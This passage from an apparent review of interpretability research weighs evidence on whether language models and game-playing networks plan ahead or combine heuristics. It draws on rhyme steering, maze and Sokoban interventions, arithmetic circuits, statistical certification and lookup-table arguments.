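Maar and colleagues call implicit planning "a universal mechanism" present even in models with one billion weights. For each of ten rhyme sounds, they averaged a model's activity at the end of first lines with that sound. They used the difference between two of these averages as a steering vector and added it at a single token, choosing the layer and position where it worked best. Most models then switched to the new rhyme about as often as they normally rhymed.

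In every model, steering changed the rhyme when applied at the last word of the first line, which sets the rhyme. Steering the activity at "brick" towards "pain" may only have the same effect as changing the written word. That change would alter the rhyme even in a model that only looks back for a sound when it nears the end of the second line. The result therefore shows that the rhyme depends on the activity at "brick", but not that the model plans its rhyme in advance.

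Ma and Rui ran separate patching experiments on the last word and the line break. The table shows how often five of their 14 models took on the other couplet's rhyme when the researchers patched all layers at one of these positions.

| Model | Last word patched | Line break patched |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 1% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
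| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

In some cases, probes can read the rhyme at the line break but patching has no effect. Ma and Rui suggest that the rhyme may be present there only because the line break attends to the last word.

Patching Gemma-3-27B one layer at a time shows that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in the early layers. Around layer 30 of 62, control passes to the line break, where patching a single layer changes up to 63% of the rhymes. Five attention heads move most of the information from the last word to the line break. Inserting only what these heads had copied from the last word of the other couplet's first line changed 57% of the rhymes. The sample was small, with five pairs of prompts and 20 completions for each, and the 63% is an average over pairs that ranged from 40% to 90%.

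The two groups' measurements largely agree on the location of the rhyme. Maar and colleagues also found that steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma3 27B and Gemma2 9B, though Ma and Rui did not test Gemma2 9B. The groups disagree about whether the other models, which keep using the last word, are planning. *What's the Plan?* counts an earlier representation that encodes properties of a later word as forward planning, and this includes the sound of "brick". Ma and Rui instead look for a separate site at the line break. But they count only the final rhyme, so even their positive result for Gemma3 27B does not show that the model chooses the earlier words to suit the rhyme.

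### Do the earlier words lead up to the rhyme?

Maar and colleagues' evidence of backward planning matters more to their claim than their steering of rhymes does. They took second lines that the models had written, deleted the first line and the last word, and had the model supply a new last word. Without the first line, the model had no earlier rhyme word to match. In every model, the new word had the original rhyme sound more often than chance. When the models had been steered toward a different rhyme, the new word had that sound about as often as it had the original sound without steering. The words before the rhyme must therefore have made that rhyme more likely.

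For example, after a first line ending in "brick", Gemma2 9B would normally write about the house enduring "every trick". Steered towards the sound of "pain", it wrote "sun and rain" instead. Even without the first line, "sun and" makes "rain" a likely ending. In the four couplets analysed in detail, the steered and unsteered lines first differ two to five words before the end. At these points, two attention heads that read from the end of the first line account for 59 to 93% of the effect of steering. These heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but usually affect the output only towards the end of the second. This resembles the late circuit in Qwen3, except that in Gemma2 the rhyme shapes the last few words.

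Hanna and Ameisen found so little backward planning partly because they measured it differently. Both groups tested Qwen3 models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and were still steering the model when it produced the last word. Strong steering towards a rhyme can make the model produce it even after words that don't suit it, which would hide a modest contribution from those words. Deleting the first line removes this influence and makes the test more sensitive. It also makes the test easier to pass, because a set phrase of three words is enough.

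The studies also differ in what the model is supposed to have planned. In Haiku, it was a particular word, whereas Maar and colleagues mostly steered towards a sound that many words share. When they tried to steer models between "night" and "light", which rhyme, they could change the probability of a word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for specific words may emerge in larger models. The open models in these studies aren't a full test of that idea, and size isn't the only factor, since the 70B Llama model showed no sign of using the rhyme at the line break.

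### Different circuits for different tasks

Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models have "piecemeal planning abilities" rather than a unified planner that uses the same machinery for articles, verbs and rhymes. The Qwen3 models that look ahead to choose "an" mostly fail to look ahead for the Spanish articles "el" and "la". They chose "la" correctly less than 60% of the time, few features for the coming noun were active, and changing those features had little effect. The models did better in Chinese, where the noun determines which measure word comes before it. Swapping the features for the planned noun in ten sentences produced the expected measure word in 20% of cases in the smallest model and up to 52% in larger ones.

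Maar and colleagues likewise found that the attention heads that carry rhyme information contribute little when a model answers a question. In that task, steering at the end of the question changed both the noun and the article before it in all 23 models, but a different head seemed to matter most. The circuits have a similar overall structure, in which information about a later word reaches an earlier choice, but they use different components.

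Hanna and Ameisen suggest that training explains the pattern. Each kind of backward planning has to be learned separately, so a model learns it first where it is common and reduces errors most. Ordinary training also does little to encourage planning. A model that wrongly predicts "a" before "accountant" receives the correct "an" from the training text before it has to predict the next word, so it never has to continue from its own mistake. A model trained on text it writes itself does have to continue from its mistakes, and they expect such training to favour planning more.

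## Which intervention results would favour one planner over many heuristics

Hanna and Ameisen concluded that language models plan piecemeal, without a single planner. That conclusion relies on knowing how a network with a single planner would have responded to the same experiments. Both explanations need to be more exact before anyone can say what they predict.

### The two explanations as formulas

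Let x be the input and a a possible answer, such as a chess move or a word. In a bag of heuristics, the score of a is

s(a | x) = Σᵢ wᵢ(a) · hᵢ(x)

Here hᵢ(x) measures how strongly pattern i is present in the input, and wᵢ(a) is how much that pattern pushes a up or down. In the toy pattern network, for example, the cornered king pushed the knight sacrifice up by 2 and the loose knight pushed it down by 1.

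A planner scores an answer by the best continuation that follows it. Russek, Momennejad and colleagues (2017), in *Predictive representations can link model-based reinforcement learning to model-free mechanisms*, give the standard formula for this. When every action has one certain result, it reduces to

s(a | x) = R(x, a) + γ · V(T(x, a))

V(x) = maxₐ [R(x, a) + γ · V(T(x, a))]

T(x, a) is the position that action a leads to from x, R(x, a) is the immediate reward, and γ is a number up to 1 that gives distant rewards less weight. A *transition* is one entry in T, such as "pushing this box right puts it on the next square". V appears on both sides of the second line, so computing it requires applying T repeatedly. In chess, the maximum becomes a minimum on the opponent's turns. A unified planner uses the same T in every position and at every depth.

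A transformer's score for an answer a is always Σⱼ u(a) · zⱼ, where zⱼ is the vector that part j adds and u(a) is the fixed vector for that answer. This is true whether the parts respond to patterns or deliver the result of a search, so finding that a network adds up contributions can't confirm either formula. The bag formula can also describe any behaviour if it may have a separate pattern for every possible input. It makes a real claim only if each pattern covers a limited part of the input and training sets each pattern's effect on the score separately. Changing one rule should then leave the others unchanged, which interventions can test.

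A network that navigates Manhattan shows how little the additive form reveals. Vafa and colleagues trained several networks on taxi routes, and Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, examined the one trained on random walks. It has features for about 4,500 intersections. Beckmann and colleagues inserted the feature for one intersection and gave the network a move. The feature for the correct next intersection grew most for 76.6% of the streets they tested, so the network has something close to T.

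But it chooses its moves by adding two influences. The feature for the current intersection favours legal moves, and a "goal compass", which represents the direction of the destination, favours moves in that direction. Without the compass, the moves stayed legal but the network became much worse at reaching distant destinations. Heading towards the destination is a heuristic that fails wherever the only route starts by leading away from it. A network can apparently represent what leads to what and still choose a move without comparing continuations. To detect planning, an experimenter has to change the network's representation of transitions and see whether an earlier choice changes as a result.

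### Closing a door inside the network

Suppose a network moves a player through a maze. A north and a south corridor lead from a hall in the west to the goal in the east, and the north corridor has a door halfway along. The player can start on any of 20 squares. The shorter route is through the door for eight of them and through the south corridor for another eight. The remaining four are in the north corridor, beyond the door.

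From one of the first eight squares, the goal is 9 steps away by the north corridor and 13 by the south. With a reward of −1 per step and γ = 1, a planner scores a first step north at −9 and a first step south at −13, so it goes north. The experimenter then changes the network's internal representation of the door from open to closed, while the input still shows an open door. This alters one transition, so that walking into the door leaves the player on the same square. The planner now scores a first step north at −15, since the player would have to step back and then walk the 13 steps by the south corridor, so it goes south.

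How a bag of heuristics responds to a closed door depends on which of its rules use the door's state. Suppose the door was closed in some training mazes, but only when the player started on one of three particular squares out of eight. The network learned a separate rule for each of these three squares, to go south when the door is closed, and its rules for the other five always point north. Alternatively, a network might have learned one rule for all eight squares, "if the door is closed, head for the south corridor". The table gives the number of starting squares from which the first step changes.

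| Starting squares | Number | Planner | Separate rules | Blanket rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North route shorter, door in the way | 8 | 8 | 3 | 8 |
| Beyond the door | 4 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| South route shorter | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Counting only the rerouted starts would not distinguish the planner from the blanket rule, which also turns the player round on the four squares beyond the door, where the door no longer matters. Enough separate rules could match the planner on all 20 squares, so the most informative starts are the five that were never paired with a closed door in training. If the network reroutes from those five but not from the four squares beyond the door, separate rules become a poor explanation.

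Changing only the first step is also not enough. *Low-Rank Dynamics-Effective Latent Carriers for Counterfactual Rollout in Learned World Models* (2026) requires a single internal edit to produce the whole intended sequence of later states without further help. The result must also differ from what happens with no edit, a random edit or an edit aimed at a different target. In the maze, the player should walk the entire south route after one edit, and marking some other door closed should not have the same effect.

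Spies, Edwards and colleagues (2024) came close to this experiment in *Transformers Use Causal World Models in Maze-Solving Tasks*. Their transformers read a list of a maze's open connections and write out the path. The researchers found features for single connections and switched them on or off in 200 examples each. These edits could make a network behave as if it were in a different maze, and switching a connection on worked better than switching one off. The mazes had no loops, so closing a passage on the route left no other way to the goal. Opening a passage can create a shortcut, so it is the closer match to the two corridors.

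### Why moving the goal is a weaker test

It may seem simpler to move the goal inside the network and see whether the player follows. But a network can pass that test with stored predictions. The *successor representation* stores, for each position, how often the player can expect to visit every other position later. The value of a position is then

V(x) = Σᵧ M(x, y) · R(y)

where M(x, y) is the stored expectation for position y. If the reward moves, the new R gives new values at once, with no need to step through T. If a door closes, M still contains visits to the squares behind it, and the player walks north into the door.

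Russek and colleagues connect this difference to a long line of rat experiments going back to the psychologist Edward Tolman. In a detour experiment, the animal learns the shortest path and then finds it blocked. A learner that works out values from single transitions can choose the new best path immediately, whereas one with stored values first has to travel the routes again, which they stress is a difference in kind and not in speed.

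According to the review *Predictive representations* (2024), people adapted to changes in both rewards and transitions, but did significantly better with changed rewards, which suggests that they mix planning with stored predictions. A network that reroutes from most of the affected squares may also be a mixture, so the experimenter should report the share of those squares from which it reroutes instead of labelling it a planner or a set of heuristics.

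### Changing the later step or cutting it off

In the maze, a *swap* replaces the network's representation of the later step "enter the goal from the north" with that of "enter the goal from the south". A planner should then change every step leading up to the entry, including the first. Rules that go straight from the starting square to the first step should still give the same first step. A swap is more informative than a deletion because researchers can test for a particular new answer, not just a worse one.

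*Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger, Lu and colleagues, 2021) illustrates such a prediction with addition. Suppose a network adds three numbers by first adding the first two. On the input 1, 2, 3, the experimenter replaces the activity that supposedly holds this partial sum with the corresponding activity from the input 4, 5, 6. The network should then output 4 + 5 + 3 = 12. With single digits there are 1,000 possible inputs and therefore a million ordered pairs, and the hypothesis has to predict the network's output correctly for every pair.

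A swap is weaker evidence of planning when the later step often follows a familiar phrase, as "rabbit" may follow "like a", because an association can then supply the right lead-in. An experimenter could avoid this problem by using an invented word, as Kim and Lee did for "a" and "an". The prompt would define the word as, say, a verb, and the experimenter would then make it the planned ending of a line. No stored phrase could lead up to the word, so a line that used it grammatically would be much better evidence of planning than "like a starving rabbit".

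A *block* leaves the later step in place but stops its information from reaching the first step. A first step that looks good only because of its consequences should then lose its advantage if the network uses a planner, but not if it uses direct rules. A chain of associations would produce the same loss as a planner, so the loss is evidence of look-ahead but can't show how the network found the later step. Combining the two edits tests the route more strictly. Once the route is blocked, swapping the later step should no longer affect the first one, and any remaining effect must reach it by another route.

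Hanna and Ameisen also used the test in which they held all other features fixed to check for intermediate features when the model chooses Chinese measure words. If changing the features for the planned noun works only when later features can also change, there must be intermediate features in later layers, even if the tool for finding features missed them.

### Moving parts to other contexts and removing them

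Activity that represents a fact should keep its meaning when an experimenter moves it to another context. Suppose the experimenter copies "the door is closed" from the two-corridor maze into a maze where the only detour starts to the north. A planner combines the copied fact with the new layout and goes north. A heuristic's activity is tied to the move it favours, so copying it should make the player go south as before, or have no effect if the new maze lacks the rest of the pattern. The correct response to the closed door must differ between the mazes, because if south were correct in both, the transfer would succeed under either explanation.

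Beckmann and colleagues ran a strict version of this test for the taxi's position. They chose pairs of intersections that were each one move from the destination but needed different moves to reach it. They subtracted the feature for the taxi's real position and added the one for the other intersection. In 200 cases, the network chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% for random intersection features. The network therefore uses a common code for positions. But because the destination was always one move away, the task did not require planning beyond the next move.

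*Ablating* a suspected shared part should cause errors in every context that needs planning, whereas ablating a heuristic should cause errors only where its pattern occurs. But both planners and heuristics rely on shared parts, such as the attention heads that read the walls, and removing those will make any network fail to find its way. A better design compares mazes where a simple rule gives the right first step with mazes where finding that step requires considering its consequences. If the network has a unified planner, ablating it should cause errors mainly in the second group, whatever the layout. Beckmann and colleagues had a check of this sort when they removed the compass, because the network still made legal moves and only its ability to reach the goal was impaired.

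### Accuracy that falls with depth

Researchers sometimes look for evidence of planning in how accuracy declines as a problem gets longer. If each step succeeds 90% of the time and one wrong step ruins the answer, accuracy at depth d is 0.9ᵈ, which is 73% for three steps, 59% for five and 35% for ten. A planner that applies T once per step would produce this curve, and so would a chain of unrelated rules that are each 90% reliable.

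The pattern of errors is more informative than accuracy. Imagine ten types of step, such as "go through a door", that can each occur in ten contexts. Network A has one shared rule per type, and its rule for doors is faulty, so it fails at doors in all ten contexts. Network B has a separate rule for each combination of type and context, and a different type is faulty in each context. Both networks fail on 10 of the 100 combinations, so if each step is equally likely to be of any type, both have accuracy 0.9ᵈ. But if a network fails at a door in one context, doors will fail in the other nine contexts if it is network A and work in all nine if it is network B.

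Real errors do not always fit this pattern. Separate rules may all fail on a type of step that is rare in training, so failures could appear across contexts without a shared mechanism. The taxi network's failures, by contrast, are scattered even though it has a good shared map. Beckmann and colleagues found that it occasionally confuses one intersection with another, because their features overlap and the signal for the true position sometimes weakens. This happens most when the taxi has made at least 60 moves and is still at least 20 from its goal, which is true of only 0.1% of positions on ordinary routes. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of long trips, and an observer who saw only its moves might have concluded that its map lacked the streets in question.

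The researchers identified the cause by strengthening the signal for the true position after every move, which raised the share of long trips without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success on forced detours rose from 63.1% to 71.9%, so those failures also have other causes. By the same measures, the network trained on shortest routes does have a poor map, since a simple classifier could reliably identify only 12.7% of intersections from its activity, compared with 99.6% for the network trained on random walks.

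Observed errors have many possible causes, so it is better to create errors deliberately. An experimenter can damage the door rule using mazes from one context, then test doors in the other nine. The experimenter can then tell network A from network B without guessing why either one fails.

### Interventions that mislead

An intervention can produce a planner's response in a network that doesn't plan. This can happen if the intervention is too strong, since a large enough push towards "south" will send the player south from anywhere, whatever the network represents. Setting a feature no higher than its largest value in ordinary runs, as Spies and colleagues did, reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the combination of features may still be unnatural. Their networks failed on mazes with more open connections than any in training when given the mazes as text, but could solve them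 when the researchers switched on the extra connections internally.

Too strong an intervention can also hide a real effect. In the taxi experiment, the edit succeeded 93% of the time when the features were added and subtracted at 1.5 times their natural size, but only 49% of the time when they were added at natural size and subtracted at three times that size. An experimenter who tries many strengths and reports the best one should therefore confirm it on further cases. Beckmann and colleagues then tested all 24,877 suitable cases, and at 94% of intersections the edit worked in more than half of the cases.

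A subtler false positive can arise when an experimenter patches a single direction in the running state. Makelov and colleagues drew attention to it in 2023, and two numbers are enough to show how it works. Let c be 1 when the door is open and −1 when it is closed, and suppose later layers ignore c. Let u be 0 in every ordinary run, although later layers would add 2u to the score of the north route if it ever changed. An open door gives the state (1, 0) and a closed door (−1, 0). The experimenter copies only the component along the diagonal direction (1, 1) from the closed-door run into the open-door run:

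(1, 0) = ½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1)

(−1, 0) = −½(1, 1) − ½(1, −1)

patched state = −½(1, 1) + ½(1, −1) = (0, −1)

Now u is −1, and the north route loses 2 points. The network never uses c, and u never carries information about the door, yet the experimenter seems to have found where the network stores and uses that information. Copying the whole state would have given (−1, 0) and changed nothing. It is therefore a warning sign when patching one direction has an effect but patching the full state has none.

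Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) report in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* that probes, learned features and causal analyses can all produce convincing explanations of networks with random weights. They recommend testing each finding against explicit rival hypotheses. For planning, that means running the same edits on an untrained copy of the network and, ideally, on a network deliberately built from heuristics.

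False negatives are just as common. If two parts can each deliver the information, as two of Leela's attention heads partly do, removing either one may change little, and only removing both shows how much the network depends on them. Language models can have much more redundancy. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* that making a model get a single fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons.

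Information can also survive an edit because it exists in several places. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) discusses this problem in Othello-GPT, where editing the board in one layer only partly worked because the unedited states of earlier moves carried the old position into later layers. Editing several layers worked better. An experimenter can also edit the wrong direction. One of the maze transformers represented each connection with two features, a general one and a specific one. Spies and colleagues think this explains why earlier attempts to edit such networks with a single probe direction failed.

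### Certifying a causal claim

Even an experimenter who avoids all these faults has tested only a sample of cases. If the eight rerouted squares were a random sample from many mazes, eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 69%, at 95% confidence. Published studies often report a single average without a margin of error.

Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, proposes a remedy. The experimenter first states which inputs X and which interventions I the claim covers, then defines a score Y between 0 and 1 for each test. The claim is about the average

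θ = E[Y(X, I)]

over those inputs and interventions. To know θ within a margin ε, with probability 1 − δ, a simple bound requires

n ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

tests. For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, that is 738 tests. If the experimenter searches all 360 of Leela's attention heads for the most important one, δ has to be divided by 360, and each head needs 1,915 tests.

The bound assumes that the experimenter fixes n in advance. Many researchers instead check the results as they arrive and stop when they look convincing, which makes chance results more likely to be published. Asiaee therefore uses confidence sequences, margins that stay valid however often the experimenter checks. A version that adapts to the variation in the scores needed 10 to 30 times fewer tests than the simplest version.

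The choice of interventions can matter more than the number of tests. Asiaee compressed part of a small image-recognition network and checked whether the compressed version responded to internal swaps as the original did. The two agreed in 98.4% of tests when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in only 55.9% when the chance was 50%. In the door experiment, a high certified score on starts that appeared with closed doors in training would not show how the network handles the starts that can distinguish a planner from a bag of heuristics. Jenner and colleagues' results likewise apply only to the puzzles that passed their filter.

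A certified score also doesn't identify the mechanism. Asiaee tested five circuits in GPT-2 Small, an early language model, for the task of choosing the right name to end a sentence. The circuits had between 3 and 13 attention heads, and all five recovered 96 to 97% of the behaviour on average. Asiaee says the method makes estimates reliable but doesn't show whether an explanation captures the real causal structure. Sun and Toneva (2026) similarly say in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* that a proposed algorithm's match with the network is necessary but not sufficient.

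Sun and Toneva's own method may help test whether a mechanism is "unified". It estimates whether two networks work in the same way without requiring a description of how either works. They built 600 transformers that use six known methods to check whether a list contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. The similarity score was high for networks with the same method, and averaged 0.43 between different methods based on sorting and 0.01 between sorting and counting. They also used the method to compare two tasks within GPT-2. A similar comparison between rhyming and choosing articles could test for a shared mechanism, though a high score wouldn't show whether that mechanism plans.

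### Testing without a complete account

A complete description of a network would make most of these indirect tests unnecessary, because researchers could read the procedure from the weights. They have come nearest to this in the small Sokoban network. For large language models, two teams have made complete description less of a priority. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to break models down into understandable components and describe how these interact. The team now prioritises work that can help AI safety within about 18 months, partly because newer models are better at solving problems without writing out their reasoning. Google DeepMind's team had already announced a similar move away from ambitious reverse-engineering in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025).

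In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues, as a working hypothesis, that researchers can now understand most neurons, even in models with trillions of weights. If this is right, experimenters will find it easier to choose what to edit. But understanding the neurons would not by itself show whether a network plans, because a neuron for "result ends in 5" can belong to a bag of heuristics or to an exact algorithm.

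Local tests don't need a complete account, but they support conclusions only about the cases they test. They can show that one mechanism handles the doors in a certain family of mazes, though the network may still fall back on a heuristic elsewhere.

### How the existing studies score

The table applies the five tests to the main studies. "Planner" means the result is hard to explain with separate heuristics, "heuristics" means it counts against a single planner, and "either" means both explanations can account for it. In the columns for swapping and blocking, "either" usually means the network looks ahead but may do so by association. A dash means the study had no close equivalent of the test. Sums have no later moves, so in the arithmetic rows an intermediate result replaces the later step. In those rows, "shared" means one procedure for many problems.

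Jenner and colleagues score "partly planner" for editing a transition because they cut the links that represent what a piece could do from its future square, which removes knowledge of the moves without replacing it with something false. Taufeeque and colleagues did insert something false when they reversed the negative values at a wall, and the route then extended through the wall. They also edited the path channels at 10,000 moments of play to force a different action, mostly with high success for the box channels, but these edits count as "either" because they changed the next action directly. Their ablation result scores "partly planner" because the network's design forces it to share kernels across all squares of the board.

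Bush and colleagues' swap favours a planner because the network completed a long route from its first push. Hanna and Ameisen's swap favours heuristics because the new rhyme appeared without a line leading up to it. Nikankin and colleagues' knockouts are consistent with either explanation, since an algorithm that draws on separate digit facts would fail in the same selective way. No study of verse has edited a transition, meaning the model's representation of which words can follow which.

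| Study | Edit a transition | Swap a later step | Block the route | Move to another context | Ablate a shared part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess: Jenner and colleagues | Partly planner | Either | Either | – | – |
| Chess: Cruz | – | Either | – | – | Mixed |
| Chess: Sandmann and colleagues | Partly planner | Either | Either | – | – |
| Sokoban: Bush and colleagues | – | Planner | – | Partly planner | – |
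| Sokoban: Taufeeque and colleagues | Planner | Either | – | – | Partly planner |
| Couplets: Lindsey and colleagues | – | Either | – | Either | – |
| Couplets: Hanna and Ameisen | – | Heuristics | – | Mixed | – |
| Couplets: Maar and colleagues | – | Either | – | – | Heuristics |
| Couplets: Ma and Rui | – | Mixed | – | – | – |
| Arithmetic: Nikankin and colleagues | – | – | – | – | Either |
| Arithmetic: Kantamneni and Tegmark | – | Either | – | – | – |
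| Arithmetic: Feucht and colleagues | – | Partly shared | – | Shared | Shared |

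## Whether heuristics and planning are true alternatives

Many of these results fit either explanation, perhaps because both can be true. The extension kernels that build routes in the Sokoban network each look like a heuristic, and an algorithm such as Clock would also produce neurons that look like heuristics.

### Four answers

Some researchers treat the difference as factual. Nikankin and colleagues treat a bag of heuristics and a general algorithm as competing explanations, and use experiments to choose between them. In the dispute over Leela, p.b. likewise assumed that the network either works through upcoming positions or recognises a stored pattern.

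The difference between heuristics and planning could also be one of degree. In a board game, a rule may apply to one position, to thousands or to all of them, and a planner's knowledge of how pieces move would be among the most general rules. The online essay *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* takes this approach by using program length to distinguish a lookup table from a program that computes a function.

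Others think both descriptions can be true at different levels. According to the "heuristics hypothesis", posted on the forum LessWrong in 2024, the most useful explanations of neural networks will consist of simple local functions whose results feed into later layers. Under this hypothesis, a network may still search or plan, but heuristics would carry out the search. McCracken and colleagues take a similar position on modular addition, treating neurons that look different as versions of one algorithm.

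The question may have no answer until someone defines "heuristic". The same LessWrong author has no settled definition and concedes that a large enough bag of heuristics could account for anything a network does. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) doesn't discuss planning, but it gives a related worry mathematical form by showing that almost any algorithm matches almost any network if researchers can choose any mapping between the two.

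### A machine that stores every answer

The most extreme alternative to working out answers is to store them all. The philosopher Ned Block (1981), in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, imagined programmers who write down every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one party always replies sensibly. A machine finds a stored conversation that begins the same way as the current one and types its next sentence. It could converse as well as a person, but Block judged that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

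A lookup table for chess would store the best move for every position, and chess programs already use such tables when seven or fewer pieces remain. A full table would make the same moves as a perfect planner, but it would only look them up, so it wouldn't be planning in the sense used here. At this extreme, stored responses and planning differ as a matter of fact, and an intervention could reveal the difference even though no game could. Changing one entry in the table would alter the move in one position, while changing a planner's representation of how knights move would alter its choices wherever a knight matters.

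Block estimated that his table would have to cover 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe, assuming 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and 100 sentences in an hour. He held that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he was arguing against a definition of intelligence. For an actual network, however, size matters a great deal. Levesque (2009) argues in *Is it Enough to Get the Behaviour Right?* that some behaviour is too complex to produce without the appropriate mental qualities. His example is adding twenty ten-digit numbers. A table for that task would need 10²⁰⁰ entries, so any system that reliably gives the right answers must be doing something other than looking them up.

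McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, rejects Block's verdict. If researchers had an intelligent program, an automatic procedure could turn it into a table without anyone writing the replies by hand. The table would be an optimised version of the program, and McDermott argues that anyone who attributes mental states to the program should attribute them to the table too. The question is easier to settle for planning than for intelligence. If the original program plans, the planning happens while the procedure fills in the table, and the finished table only stores the results.

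Another reply, *Behaviorism and psychologism*, holds that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. That reply doesn't work for chess, because a complete table of best moves would produce perfect play.

### Half a million sums and 3,200 neurons

Real networks fall somewhere between a table and a fully general rule. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hajek that an intelligent program must be of reasonable size, so that it compresses information about the world. Description length makes this idea precise. The description length of a set of answers is the number of bits in the shortest program that produces them. Its value depends on the programming language, but only up to a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates one language into the other. If a network makes mistakes, one has to add the cost of listing the exceptions:

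total length = length of the rule + length of the exceptions

Llama3-8B has a single token for every number up to 1,000. There are 501,501 additions with answers in that range, counting 2 + 3 and 3 + 2 separately, and Nikankin and colleagues studied 3,200 neurons for addition. That is about 157 sums per neuron, so each sum can't have its own neuron.

The ratio is weaker evidence against stored sums than it seems. Each of these neurons has two input vectors and one output vector, each with 4,096 numbers, so together the neurons contain about 39 million weights. A table of the 501,501 answers, at about 10 bits per answer, takes about 5 million bits and could fit into those weights many times over. The neurons' activity maps are better evidence, because many neurons respond to regular regions rather than to scattered pairs of numbers.

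A rough calculation can compare the heuristics with exact addition. If each heuristic takes 31 bits to write down (ten for each end of a range, three for the type of rule and eight for its strength), 3,200 heuristics take about 99,000 bits. A program for schoolbook addition might take 100 characters, or 800 bits. But Llama3-8B got 3% of the additions wrong in the study, which used numbers up to 300. At that rate, it would take up to 247,000 bits to list which of the 501,501 answers are wrong and what the model outputs instead.

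| Description of the model's answers | Rule (bits) | Exceptions (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Table of every answer | 5,000,000 | 0 | 5,000,000 |
| Exact addition | 800 | 247,000 | 247,800 |
| Heuristics that predict none of the errors | 99,000 | 247,000 | 346,000 |
| Heuristics that predict all the errors | 99,000 | 0 | 99,000 |

On these assumptions, the heuristics and exact addition are both much shorter descriptions of the answers than a table is. The heuristics are the better description only if they also predict many of the model's mistakes, and Nikankin and colleagues have only partly explained those mistakes. For a model that made no mistakes, exact addition would be more than 100 times shorter than the heuristics.

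Description length therefore gives "degree" a clear meaning, but it measures only the answers, not the mechanism that produces them. A complete table of correct sums has the same short description as an adding machine, because both give the same answers. *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* uses the length of the program itself instead. Its example is a system tested on 100 inputs of a billion bits each, with outputs of the same length. A plain table of the results would take at least 200 billion bits, so a much shorter program must be doing something other than listing them. The same reasoning rules out a table for Levesque's sums in any network that could exist, but not for Llama's additions, because the model is large enough to store one.

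### A fast adder is also a list of checks

In an online discussion of the 2024 Othello-GPT study, one reader objected that any fast parallel computation can look like a mass of unrelated local rules. The reader's example was a circuit that adds binary numbers. In the schoolbook method, each column has to wait for the carry from the column to its right. The fast circuit computes all the carries at once. If the columns have the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on from the right, and aᵢ and bᵢ are the two digits in column i, the carry into column i is 1 whenever this condition holds for at least one earlier column j:

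aⱼ = 1 and bⱼ = 1, and every column between j and i contains at least one 1

For example, 3 + 5 is 011 + 101 in binary. Column 0 contains two 1s, and columns 1 and 2 contain one each, so a carry reaches column 3 and the answer is 1000, or 8.

For numbers with ten binary digits, the circuit makes 55 of these checks in parallel. Each check looks at a few columns and affects one digit of the answer. A researcher who found the checks one at a time in a network would see 55 narrow rules in no particular order, although together they always produce the correct answer.

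Computer scientists have a criterion, called uniformity, for when such a collection counts as an algorithm. A circuit accepts inputs of only one size, so a method for numbers of every length requires a family of circuits. The family is uniform if a single program can generate the circuit for any given size. Without this requirement, a family can do things that no program can. For example, the nth circuit could simply contain the answer to whether the nth computer program ever stops. Together, these circuits would solve the halting problem, which Alan Turing proved that no program can solve. The fast adder is uniform because the condition above gives every check for every length.

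A short recipe generates all the patterns that make a move legal in Othello, by combining each square with each direction and each number of enemy discs that fits on the board. This gives the 1,036 patterns that the 2024 study counted on the standard 8×8 board, and 2,256 on a 10×10 board. A network with a neuron for each pattern would therefore be running an algorithm in parallel. Othello-GPT comes fairly close, since its neurons match about three quarters of the patterns almost perfectly. Its rules for tracking who owns each disc may be less regular. The A4 rule is sometimes wrong, and nobody has shown that one recipe would generate it and all the others.

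A single network with a fixed board can't show whether training finds the same recipe at every size. McCracken and colleagues could compare sizes because they trained networks to add with many different moduli. Their recipe is the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. With m randomly chosen frequencies and modulus n, they prove that the right answer outscores every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

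m > (2 ln n − 2 ln(2 − 2ρ)) / (ln(π/δ) − 1)

The highest possible score is m, so δ = 0.5 requires a lead of m/2. For a 90% chance of such a lead, 14 frequencies are enough with modulus 59, and 25 are enough with modulus 5,900. In trained networks, the number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. This is good evidence that one method describes the whole range of networks, even though their neurons differ in detail.

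### One network, two descriptions

The adder supports the view that heuristics and algorithms can be descriptions of the same thing at different levels. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) gives an example small enough to check by hand. The task is to compare two pairs of objects and say whether both pairs match or both differ. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

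They also build a network for this task. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers for the first pair, one neuron has the activation max(0, x₁ − x₂), so it responds when x₁ is larger. Another has the activation max(0, x₂ − x₁), so it responds when x₂ is larger. Neither neuron represents "same", but their activations are equal exactly when x₁ = x₂, so the two together correspond to the algorithm's variable for whether the first pair matches. Each neuron follows a simple rule about size, and the network also carries out the algorithm.

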